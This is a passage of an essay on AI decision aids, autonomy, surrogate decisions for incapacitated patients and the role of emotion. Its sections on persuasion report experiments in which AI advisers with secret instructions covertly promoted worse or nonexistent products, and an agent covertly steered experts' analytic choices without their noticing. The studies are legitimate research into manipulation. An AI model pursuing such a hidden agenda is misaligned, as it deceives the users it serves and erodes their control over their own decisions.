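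Koralus also argues that wording matters less often than popular books suggest, and cites an analysis that found no evidence that nudging works after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. But if nudges have little effect, they also pose little threat to anyone's autonomy, so his case depends mainly on what AI adds.

Warning labels on sugary drinks barely affect people with poor self-control, whom they are supposed to help, and have more effect on people who do not need them and dislike them. Sunstein suggests that AI could personalize nudges so that each person gets the right one. Koralus objects that if everyone sees something different, citizens have no shared experience to argue about and cannot hold the nudgers to account. He also doubts that anyone would buy an assistant that shows them gruesome warnings, so he expects such systems to serve whoever controls them centrally.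 His doubt about demand seems too strong, because people do pay for software that blocks websites they want to avoid.

The other addition is scope, because if people make most decisions through an AI system, the assumptions about the world built into it filter everything they could learn from. Koralus compares this with workplace pensions. Employees who could count on a final-salary pension had no need to plan, and were badly prepared when employers withdrew it. A new default may solve today's problem but leave people just as unprepared for the next change.

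Both men would condemn an adviser with a hidden aim to mislead. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave 233 people AI advice on purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and on emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Some of the AI advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option, which in the shopping scenarios could be a product that did not exist. These advisers multiplied the odds that people preferred a worse option by roughly five to eight. Most users still called them helpful, including at least 78% in the shopping scenarios. Users therefore can't be relied on to notice when someone has broken a duty of transparency.

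### Socratic systems

Koralus proposes that AI systems should act like good philosophy tutors. Such a tutor makes sure that students have considered the main questions on a topic and can defend whatever they conclude, without trying to win them over to her own theory.

Koralus starts from how a question can change someone's mind. Many people think knowledge is a justified belief that happens to be true. Then someone asks about a person who looks at a stopped watch at noon and correctly believes that it is noon. Most people agree this person does not know the time, so they revise their theory. Koralus argues that the new view is their own, whether the question came from a book, a friend or a machine, because they changed their minds using their own judgment.

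He calls the goal *erotetic equilibrium*, from the Greek word for a question. A judgment is in equilibrium if it would survive an appropriate range of further questions. Someone in a hurry might order fish and vegetables from a delivery app, and would make the same choice after careful thought. If the app shows a large banner for the most popular dish nearby, she may order that instead because she fears missing out, a reason she would reject on reflection. The banner is true and removes no options, but it moves her judgment away from equilibrium.

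Koralus thinks people only need to respond to relevant questions that arise, and that communities work out over time which questions are relevant. A scientist, for example, can ignore the possibility that a demon is deceiving her. The software would draw on lists of these questions, keep the burden on its user low, and protect privacy strictly enough for people to think freely while using it. It might ask the 74-year-old which parts of his week would change if he became incontinent, and whether he would regret waiting if the cancer spread.

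The choice of questions can still steer the patient. Ten questions about incontinence and one about cancer would favour monitoring, even if the system said nothing false. Koralus accepts that a tutor's own views guide her questions and that a sophist can resemble a philosopher. He answers that the system must itself be seeking the truth, but a patient can't easily check whether it is.

Options that are on a par pose a harder problem. A student choosing between medicine and philosophy might be able to defend either career against every relevant question. The order of the questions could then determine which career she chooses, and either choice would meet Koralus's standard. He allows that a tutor and a student can reach different equilibria, so equilibrium alone can't show that nobody pushed her towards one career.

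The proposal is also largely untested. Koralus cites an experiment in which conversations with an AI lastingly reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But those conversations were meant to talk people out of their beliefs, so the result is better evidence that persuasion works than that open-ended questioning does.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that an AI agent writes the code and offers advice, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Each worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory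 service raised farm productivity and recommend whether to extend the service to all farms or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%.

The analysts faced five decisions with no single right answer, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
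| Method of comparison | Compare levels, with adjustments | Compare changes over time |
| Farms to assess | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the service | Extend it |

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. It had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. Nobody told the analysts about this, and none of them guessed.

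On the first four decisions, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that experience, education and self-rated expertise did not reliably protect people from the agent's influence.

The agent's influence was hard to see afterwards. Participants remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

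The coin flip for the recommendation itself moved the share of analysts who chose a given option by 17 percentage points, compared with 72 points for the earlier decisions, and chance could explain the 17-point shift (p = 0.069). With only 50 recommendations to compare, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly, because the earlier decisions affected whether the estimate passed the board's threshold. In an unplanned analysis by Herdagdelen and colleagues, the four earlier coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

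The agent improved the work in other respects. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. So the analysts became more competent in the ordinary sense, but they lost much of their influence over the result.

The trial used one task with artificial data. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, notes that the participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and that nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after 17 people had started. The agent was also told to take a side, which most agents are not. But an agent without such instructions was not neutral either, since it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

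Expertise may help more when there are mistakes to find. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports on 20 professionals who used an agent on a data-science test from a company's hiring process. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up speed to check the agent's work. In Anthropic's trial, both options were defensible, so checking for errors would not have revealed the agent's influence.

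### Does honest persuasion violate autonomy?

Mill named reasoning and persuasion among the acceptable ways to influence a competent adult. By his standard, the analysts have little reason to complain, because the agent told them the truth and left them free to refuse. A good argument for measuring yield per hectare is equally good whoever makes it. Defenders of relational autonomy also point out that people get most of their reasons from others.

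This defence assumes that the arguments persuaded the participants. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were convinced or just went along. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which looks more like going along. Repeating the agent's arguments later fits either explanation, because people often find reasons for a choice after making it. They do this without AI too. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers altered listing prices, and the altered prices influenced experienced estate agents as much as students. The students admitted the influence, while most of the estate agents credited their professional judgment.

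Even the analysts whom the arguments convinced had usually heard only one side. The agent rarely explained why a competent expert might choose the other option. The analysts also did not know that it had a side to argue, whereas a judge knows that a lawyer does and hears the other side too. Most of them would have made the opposite choice if the coin had landed the other way.

Theories of autonomy differ on whether these decisions were the analysts' own. If endorsement is enough, as in Frankfurt's account, the decisions belonged to the analysts who stood by them. For Dworkin, the answer depends on whether the hidden instructions count as manipulation. By Koralus's standard, it is doubtful that the choices were the analysts' own, since many never faced the obvious question of why a colleague might disagree. One test would be to tell each analyst about the coin flip, present the best case for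 the other option, and see whether she keeps her choice.

The stronger complaint is about independence. An analyst can make an argument her own by adopting it, as students do with their teachers' arguments. But an employer who asks for her signature usually wants evidence that someone besides the machine has judged the question, and after this trial a signature is weaker evidence of such judgment. If many teams use an agent with the same default preferences, their reports will tend to agree, and a reader who treats that agreement as independent confirmation commits correlation neglect.

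KIberblick reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent had stated its preference before the analyst took a position. The remedies take little effort to try. Agents could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view first. Turner suggests giving an agent standing instructions to point out where a competent analyst might decide differently and explain why.

### What people hand over in practice

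Records of real use show extensive delegation, though mostly at work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 coding sessions. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Decisions about how to do a task can also shape its outcome. In the analyst trial, choices about how to measure and compare largely determined the recommendation. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports on a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. In more than half of them, people delegated consequential tasks. These tasks were not necessarily personal decisions, so the figure does not show how many people let a chatbot decide whether they should change jobs or leave a partner.

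In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a small market experiment, Claude interviewed volunteers about what they wanted to sell, what they hoped to buy and how they liked to negotiate. Agents with these instructions then traded the volunteers' belongings on their behalf. Some agents ran on Opus, a stronger model, and others on Haiku, a weaker one. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the stronger agents got better prices, but both groups of volunteers rated the fairness of their deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06. Of the 28 people who had both kinds of agent in different rounds, 11 preferred the round with the weaker one.

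The volunteers had set their own goals, so their agents pursued aims that were authentically theirs. But the volunteers lacked a way to tell how well an agent had served those aims, and Buijsman and colleagues consider this kind of failure signal part of competence. Even so, 46% of the volunteers said they would pay for such an agent service.

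## What changes if decision-makers depend on other people?

The rational-agent and autonomous-individual models both assume a fully developed adult. Neither explains how that person learned to weigh evidence and question their own desires, or what should happen when they are too ill to do so. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) that people become and remain independent reasoners only through the care of others. *Epistemic Injustice and Illness* summarizes his complaint that Western moral philosophers have designed their ideas of a good life for an independent, rational and autonomous person, although people fit that description only for part of their lives and only to a degree, and some never do.

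### MacIntyre's argument

MacIntyre starts from biology, which he had once tried to leave out of ethics. First Things' *Still Waiting for Benedict* quotes his admission that this was an error. Humans are animals that are born helpless, fall ill, get hurt and often end life helpless again. Before they can speak, small children can pursue goals intelligently, as dolphins do, but they cannot yet ask whether a goal is worth pursuing.

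To become a practical reasoner, a child has to learn to step back from a desire and judge it, and to imagine several realistic futures and choose between them. She can't teach herself this, because at first her desires are all she has to go on. Someone has to care for her even when she gives nothing in return, and sometimes refuse what she wants. If the care depended on her pleasing people, she would learn to do that instead of judging for herself.

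Adults still need other people to correct them, because they get facts wrong and misjudge themselves, often in ways they can't see. The 74-year-old with prostate cancer may be sure he could never bear incontinence, while a friend who remembers how he coped with a broken hip thinks he could. Illness or old age may later leave him unable to form a judgment or act on it.

People receive this care from parents and teachers, whom they can seldom repay, and give it to children, patients and neighbours, some of whom will always need more than they can return. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* describes the book's subject as the "social needs and social debts" of human beings. MacIntyre concludes that people need both the virtues of an independent reasoner and what he calls the virtues of acknowledged dependence, which include generosity and knowing how to accept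 help.

MacIntyre's argument is hard to dispute for children but weaker for healthy adults, many of whom decide well by themselves for years. He can reply that these adults rely on habits that others taught them and will need correction again, but that does not mean they should share every decision.

*Flourishing within vulnerability* notes the American philosopher Eva Kittay's concern for the "dependency worker", her term for someone who looks after a person who can't manage alone. Carers put another person's needs first, so they have less time and money for their own plans and come to depend on others themselves. Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, argues that society therefore owes carers support. She also insists that people who will never reason independently matter as much as anyone else. If the 74-year-old's daughter would have to nurse him after surgery, a tool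 that covers only his own comfort will leave out the burden on her, which he may care about a great deal.

### Does autonomy need other people, or partly consist of them?

In 2000 the philosophers Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar published *Relational Autonomy*, a collection of feminist essays. They proposed to revise the ideal of autonomy, which some feminists had wanted to abandon because it seemed to celebrate a self-sufficient man. Relational autonomy is the view that relations with other people form and sustain a person's ability to govern herself. Diana Meyers, a philosopher also in this tradition, treats autonomy as a set of skills. A woman who has never had anyone to question her community's rules with may not have learned how to question them.

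Accounts based on Ubuntu, a body of African thought about community, focus even less on the individual. In *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum (2022) explains that Ubuntu roots a person's identity in connections with others and judges actions by whether they connect people or separate them. She quotes the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who contrasts Kant's view that people have dignity because they can govern themselves with his own account, in which they have it because they can live in community. On Metz's account, a choice that a family reaches together is not inferior to one that an individual makes alone.

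These writers combine two claims that need different evidence. The causal claim is that people need relationships to acquire and keep the abilities that autonomy requires. The constitutive claim is that certain relationships are part of what autonomy is. Suppose two equally capable women refuse an operation, and their doctors accept both refusals. One of them has a husband who would have overruled her if he had disagreed. If relationships only cause autonomy, the two women may be equally autonomous. If certain relationships are part of autonomy, the woman with the controlling husband is less autonomous even though her refusal was accepted, because she decides only with his permission.

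MacIntyre's account of childhood supports only the causal claim. A child needs other people to become a reasoner, but a child also needs food, and food is not part of reasoning. *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* calls relationality an intrinsic characteristic of a person because nobody can survive or pursue their goals alone, but this too supports only the causal claim. The example of the two women is better evidence for the constitutive claim, though a critic could say that the controlling husband threatens the woman's freedom but leaves her autonomy intact.

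If relationships matter only for their effects, a machine that taught and corrected people as well as a friend does would be as good as a friend. If relationships are part of autonomy itself, software could replace them only if it could have the same kind of relationship with a person.

### Other people in the decision matrix

Kempt and colleagues show how a relational account changes the calculation in their insurance example, where a woman who thinks she has a 20% chance of illness does best without insurance. A standard analysis takes her options, probabilities, utilities and decision rule as her own. In practice, other people influence all of them, and their influence can change the answer:

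- **Options:** a colleague might tell her about a cheaper plan that she had not considered.
- **Probabilities:** if a doctor convinces her that her chance of illness is really 60%, the premium plan becomes the best choice.
- **Utilities:** people tend to undervalue future benefits. If a friend's account of being ill without insurance leads her to lower that outcome from 0 to −20, the expected utility of having no insurance falls from 8 to 4, and the basic plan wins with 4.8.
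- **Decision rule:** relatives who know her well may help her see that she can't live with much risk. If she therefore chooses the plan with the least bad worst case, she takes the basic plan.

Kempt and colleagues think machines can give some of this help. Charts make small risks easier to grasp, and a chatbot's questions can prompt reflection. They imagine a pregnant woman in a very conservative community who is considering an abortion and can't discuss it with her family. A chatbot could tell her about clinics, help her plan her finances, and help her separate her own wishes from what people around her expect. Her relationships limit her autonomy, and the chatbot partly makes up for that.

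They still conclude that people "should not automate" their relations. They argue that a chatbot matches a user's words to patterns from other people, while a friend judges her character. They add that a chatbot has no interests of its own and that nobody can blame it for bad advice. The argument about patterns may weaken as software collects more detail about each user, and friends also generalize from people they have known. The argument about blame is stronger because it does not depend on how good the advice is. A friend who gives careless advice has wronged the user and may owe her an apology.

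### Predicting what an incapacitated patient would want

People depend on others most when they can't decide at all. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites estimates that a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when key decisions arise. Doctors should then follow any instructions the patient gave earlier. If there are none, a surrogate, usually a relative, tries to make the decision the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgment. If nobody knows enough about the patient for that, the surrogate chooses what would benefit the patient most.

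*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stopped at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and receives food and water artificially. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want this to continue.

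Surrogates are often wrong about patients' wishes. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 studies in which people said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations and their surrogates tried to guess the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, cites a similar finding that such discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

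*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested a simple alternative, a rule based on surveys of Americans. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases, which were easier than average. If doctors saw almost no chance of such a recovery for S, the rule would predict refusal. In one of the surveys behind the rule, 75% of adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule also predicts refusal for the other 25%, so it could be wrong about as many as one in four.

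In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a fuller version, the patient preference predictor, which would also use facts such as age, sex and religion. They considered using it to inform discussions between doctors and surrogates, to set a default that a surrogate could reject, or to set a strong default that only compelling evidence about the patient's values could override.

Critics objected that a decision about S should not be based on other people's preferences. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalized predictor, which they call a "digital psychological twin". It is a language model trained further on a patient's own emails, medical records and answers to questions about treatment. It might predict that S would want to continue even if most women like her would not.

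Researchers have tested only related ideas. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic data, one used data of the kind found in medical records and one used richer personal information. All three predicted the answers better than participants' partners did, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng reports that GPT-4, now an old model, predicted people's choices between treatments with 70.5% accuracy after seeing some of their other choices. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten and then levelled off.

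These tests compare predictions with what competent people say about imaginary situations, but nobody can ask S whether a prediction is right. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to critics, that the same problem affects judgments by surrogates.

Average accuracy can also hide errors about particular groups. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of mistrust rooted in history. A model trained mainly on data from the majority could wrongly predict that these patients would refuse resuscitation. Personal data should reduce this problem, but a language model given few relevant emails may fall back on the views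 most common in its original training data.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a personalized predictor is unnecessary if the patient left relevant evidence, because people can read it themselves, and unhelpful if she did not, because the model has nothing personal to work from. But relevant evidence can exist and still be hard to find. Earp and colleagues imagine a predictor that finds an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live as his friend's father did after a stroke. His family could weigh that email without trusting the model's prediction.

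### Why a correct prediction is not a decision

Funer and Hempeler argue that even a predictor that was always right would not give doctors what an advance directive, a patient's written instructions, gives them. They draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who described directives as "performative". A directive is evidence of what someone wants, but writing it is also an act of deciding. Similarly, a woman has not voted until she casts her ballot, even if a pollster knows exactly how she will vote.

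Earp and colleagues largely agree, and propose the predictor for cases where no directive exists. The objection also applies to surrogates, because a husband's guess about S is no more her decision than a computer's is. It is a good reason for hospitals to help people write directives, but it doesn't justify choosing the less accurate of two guesses when it is too late to ask the patient.

The case for letting families decide rests on the fact that some patients care who chooses their treatment. Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether this matters more than which treatment the patient gets. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, a 2026 review, cites studies in which most older Korean and Japanese adults preferred to leave medical decisions to their families. In *Using a self-directed workbook to support advance care planning*, a study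 of Canadian care homes, one 88-year-old resident said that her family should "balance my wishes with their own", while another resident of the same age wanted his sons to follow his rules exactly. Even a perfect forecast of the first resident's treatment preferences would not be enough to decide for her, because she wants her family to weigh their own wishes too.

Surrogates often find this responsibility distressing. Relias Media's *Making health decisions for others not easy on surrogate* reports on a review of 40 studies in which at least a third of surrogates experienced stress, guilt or doubt. Knowing which treatment the patient would have wanted was the most common source of relief, so a good predictor of patients' preferences might help. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea, though they wanted to decide for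 themselves how to use the prediction.

A prediction can become a decision if the patient adopts it while she still has capacity. She could state that doctors should follow the predictor if she loses capacity. Other commentators suggest that the software draft her directive while she can still correct it. This calls for care because, in the trial of 50 analysts, people who mostly followed an agent's suggestions still felt that the result was their own.

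### Supported decision-making

Disability law has moved away from letting some people decide for others. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else, and requires states to give them access to the support they may need to use that capacity. Supported decision-making means helping a person reach and express a decision instead of deciding for them. A supporter might explain a treatment in plain words, interpret gestures, or wait for the time of day when the person thinks most clearly.

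This differs from a preference predictor in its starting point. A doctor who applies substituted judgment first finds that a patient lacks capacity and then asks what she would have chosen, whereas a supporter asks what would enable her to choose now. The UN committee that monitors the convention said in 2014 that states should replace substitute decision-making. When nobody can establish a person's will despite serious efforts, it called for the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences. For someone like S, that is close to substituted judgment, and a predictor could contribute to it. When Canada and Australia ratified the convention, they declared that they understood it to permit substitute decisions in some circumstances.

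*Towards a shared and supported decision-making model* (Pujol, Foley and Hogan, 2025) proposes combining this support with shared decision-making, in which doctors, patients and often relatives deliberate together. Its example, a composite of several real cases, is Mrs Mia, a 75-year-old with advanced cancer. Her son objected to morphine because it made her drowsy and confused, and she never contradicted him. But when a nurse gave her an extra dose while he was away, she and the nurse would sometimes smile and agree not to tell him. A predictor trained on what Mrs Mia said in front of her son could have predicted that she wanted less morphine, but the nurse learned something different because Mrs Mia trusted her.

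### Paternalism, pressure and dependence on machines

Critics worry that relational autonomy permits paternalism, because it gives outsiders grounds to say that someone's wishes are not really their own. Pujol and colleagues discuss a 63-year-old woman with terminal bone cancer who sometimes wanted to stop life-sustaining treatment to avoid burdening her daughter, and at other times wanted to live longer. She asked the doctors to let her daughter decide, and the daughter wanted every possible treatment. The woman was competent, but she had put her family first all her life.

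Philosophers disagree about whether such a wish is autonomous. On John Christman's procedural account, the answer depends on whether she would stand by her values after reflecting on her life, whatever those values are. Substantive accounts also require particular attitudes. Mackenzie, for example, thinks an autonomous person must regard herself as entitled to decide, which this woman may not. A doctor who applied Mackenzie's test could conclude that her refusal was not autonomous and need not be respected.

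Defenders reply that people with limited autonomy need more help making decisions, rather than someone else to decide for them. In *Relational autonomy in end-of-life care ethics*, Gómez-Vírseda, de Maeseneer and Gastmans (2020) treat autonomy as a matter of degree and hold that even compromised autonomy deserves respect. Pujol and colleagues let the patient make the final decision. This reply answers the objection only if the law requires doctors to follow a competent patient's wish even when they doubt how far it is her own.

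It is also unclear which influences are legitimate. Gómez-Vírseda and colleagues describe Mr Philip, a dying man in Belgium who asked for euthanasia, withdrew the request after talking to a priest, and renewed it after a frightening bleed and an argument with his sister. His doctors can't determine which of these decisions to follow just from knowing that relationships shape his choice. Kempt and colleagues suggest that legitimate helpers help a person fill in her decision matrix without removing options or attaching rewards and penalties to them. But the agent in the analyst trial steered people without doing either. And a daughter who tells her father that his death would break her heart changes his payoffs without doing anything wrong.

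*Grounds for surrogate decision-making in Japanese clinical practice* reports a clearer case. A woman refused a feeding tube for her father because neither she nor her sister could have cared for him at home, and she recalls that she "shut [her] eyes to his pain and wishes". If he had weighed his daughters' lives and refused the tube for their sake, the decision would have been his. Dignum's version of Ubuntu may blur this distinction. She denies that it subordinates individual rights, but she also endorses a rule that lets people breach an ethical principle if doing so will probably strengthen communal relationships. Article 12 offers a better safeguard by requiring protection against conflicts of interest and undue influence. This can be as simple as talking to the patient alone.

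Even if dependence is normal, MacIntyre's argument gives some reason to treat depending on a chatbot differently from depending on people. Good parents and teachers try to make a child able to reason without them, while a company may profit when its users keep coming back. People also give as well as receive, but a user gives a chatbot nothing it needs. However, a library needs nothing from its readers either, and nobody objects to relying on one. The lack of reciprocity is therefore no reason to avoid software, only a reason not to let it crowd out friends and carers.

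### What people could delegate

A relational view supports delegating to software the work that helps people decide together, such as searching records, explaining options, translating, and helping people set down their wishes while they can. Work on the personalized predictor has moved in this direction. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes the predictor as a "patient co-pilot" that learns a person's priorities by taking them through scenarios.

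If decision-makers depend on other people, there is less reason to let a predictor choose for them. Some writers have proposed giving an algorithm the authority to decide for patients who have no legal surrogate. It might well have more information about them than a doctor who has just met them, but a person should still be responsible for the decision. *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* (Sim and Choo, 2026) reports that people who tried prototypes of AI agents for end-of-life planning asked whether an agent would make *their* decision or the *right* one. They distrusted agents that seemed to improve on their wishes, and preferred ones with a narrow, clearly stated role.

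How firm these limits are depends on which of the two claims about relationships is right. If other people matter only because they help patients reason and get the care they want, hospitals should delegate more to software as it gets better at both. If relationships are part of autonomy, some decisions should stay with people who know the patient, however accurate the software becomes, unless the patient has chosen otherwise. Either way, the best use of a predictor for S is probably to find what she wrote about illness and dependence and show it to her husband and parents. That would give them more to discuss than a bare estimate that she would refuse treatment, which would only support one side.

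## Do emotions spoil a decision or inform it?

People who face a serious medical decision are often frightened, and relatives who decide for them may be grieving. Most decision software does not account for these feelings. In the Boltzmann formula, a choice made in panic counts as random error around a stable utility, and vendors who promise decisions free of emotion treat emotion as a bias to remove. Some researchers instead want systems to treat emotion as a signal to detect and adapt to, perhaps by explaining advice differently to an anxious user. *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (2025) notes that research on explaining AI advice has mostly assumed a purely logical user, and that designers still lack clear guidelines for responding to users' emotions.

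Even a system that detected fear perfectly could not determine whether the fear should influence the decision. That depends on whether emotions distort people's view of a decision or give them information about it.

### Damasio's card game

The best-known evidence that emotion helps people make decisions comes from patients with brain damage. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied people with injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain. One of them, known as E.V.R., was still intelligent and could solve social problems when someone described them to him, but in his own life he repeatedly made choices that harmed him and did not learn from the results.

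Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that experience attaches bodily feelings to the outcomes a person imagines. Someone who once lost her savings in a risky venture may feel her stomach tighten when she considers another. The feeling steers her away from the option, sometimes without her noticing. On this account, E.V.R. could list his options and predict their consequences, but none of them felt good or bad to him.

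In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) reproduced the problem in the laboratory with a card game, now called the Iowa gambling task. Players start with $2,000 in play money and pick cards one at a time from four decks, without knowing that the game ends after 100 cards. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty, and the penalties are too irregular for players to calculate which decks are best.

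| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in 10 cards | Net result of 10 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

The 44 healthy players tried every deck, at first favoured A and B, and then moved to C and D. Patient E.V.R. and six others with similar injuries kept going back to A and B. Nine people with damage to other parts of the brain played like the healthy group, so brain damage in general was not the cause. After a large penalty, E.V.R.'s group avoided the deck for a while, as healthy players did, but returned to it sooner.

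*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), a follow-up by the same group, measured how much players' skin sweated, a sign of emotional arousal. Before they could say which decks were bad, healthy players began to choose well and to sweat more when about to pick from a risky deck. The patients never developed this sweating response. Some of them worked out which decks were bad and still chose from them.

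### What the players knew

The follow-up seemed to show that feelings guide people before knowledge does. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the researchers had asked the wrong questions. The original players had to answer open questions, such as what they knew about the game, and people often leave out things they are unsure of. Maia and McClelland gave 20 students a detailed questionnaire after the first 20 cards and then after every ten. The students rated each deck, estimated its average result, and named the deck they would keep if they could have only one.

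At every stage, most students could identify a deck that had done well for them so far. They reported the good strategy more reliably than they followed it, perhaps because they were still exploring the other decks. In a later exchange with Damasio's group, Maia and McClelland (2005) added that at least 80% of the students knew that C and D were the good decks by the fiftieth card, about when the original players had begun to report a hunch.

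Maia and McClelland offered another explanation of the patients' behaviour. The large penalties in decks A and B come late, so these decks are better at the start, and players must later abandon a preference they have learned. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reshuffled the cards to remove this early advantage, patients played about as well as healthy people. If the patients lacked the feelings that mark bad options, they should have failed at the reshuffled game too.

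Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that their theory concerns emotional signals, whether or not people also have conscious knowledge. They suggested that the signal to abandon a losing deck is itself emotional. This reply protects the theory but makes it harder to test, because almost any signal that stops a habit could then count as a somatic marker. Their stronger evidence is that some patients knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway, although difficulty in dropping a learned preference might also explain this.

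Later evidence for the bodily signals is weak. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues pooled studies of healthy players and found a correlation of 0.22 between sweating before a choice and playing well, which accounts for about 5% of the differences in performance (*Sweating the small stuff*, 2019). The true correlation may be lower, because journals tend to publish positive results. Wright and Rakow ran two experiments with a simpler game and found that sweating before a choice did not reliably predict good choices, though each experiment had only 36 participants (*Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, 2023).

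Healthy people do not play the game especially well either. In *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) found that the students in that experiment took only about 14 of their 100 cards from deck A but 22 to 27 from deck B, depending on which questionnaire they had answered. Players lose the same amount overall from either deck, but they win on nine out of ten cards from B. Frequent small wins apparently attracted players whatever they felt or knew.

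The evidence still supports the narrower claim that reasoning ability alone is not enough for good decisions, since damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion can ruin a person's everyday decisions while leaving intelligence intact. The card game results do not show that bodily feelings identify the better option before people know which one it is. Bechara and colleagues also accept that emotion can do harm, and note that in some tasks patients without normal emotional reactions decide better than healthy people. In one investment game, such patients earned more because they kept investing, while healthy players grew cautious after a win or a loss.

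### Emotions as judgments of value

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives a different argument for emotion, one that does not rely on experiments. She holds that emotions are judgments of value. To fear something is to believe that it threatens something that matters to one's life and that one does not fully control. A father's grief for his son includes the judgment that someone irreplaceable is gone. If she is right, removing emotion from a decision would not reveal the person's true values, because the emotion contains them.

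It also follows from Nussbaum's view that emotions can be wrong in two ways. A woman who fears a lump in her breast may be wrong about the danger, if the lump is harmless, or about how much is at stake, if she would come to see that what she feared losing matters less than she thought. Critics object that some fears persist after the belief has gone, as when a passenger is sure that flying is safe but is still terrified at take-off. Nussbaum could reply that the passenger holds two conflicting beliefs, but it seems more natural to say that his fear is no longer a judgment he accepts.

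The philosopher Sabine Roeser applies a similar view to technological risks. She draws on the psychologist Paul Slovic, who found that ordinary people estimate the yearly deaths from an activity about as well as experts do, yet disagree with experts about how risky it is. Experts mostly judged risk by the expected number of deaths. Other people also considered whether those exposed had agreed to the risk, whether the same people got the benefits, and whether there were alternatives. Slovic's group listed 18 such considerations. *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* (Roeser, 2012) argues that people notice these features through emotions such as indignation and compassion, and that experts who rely on numbers tend to miss them.

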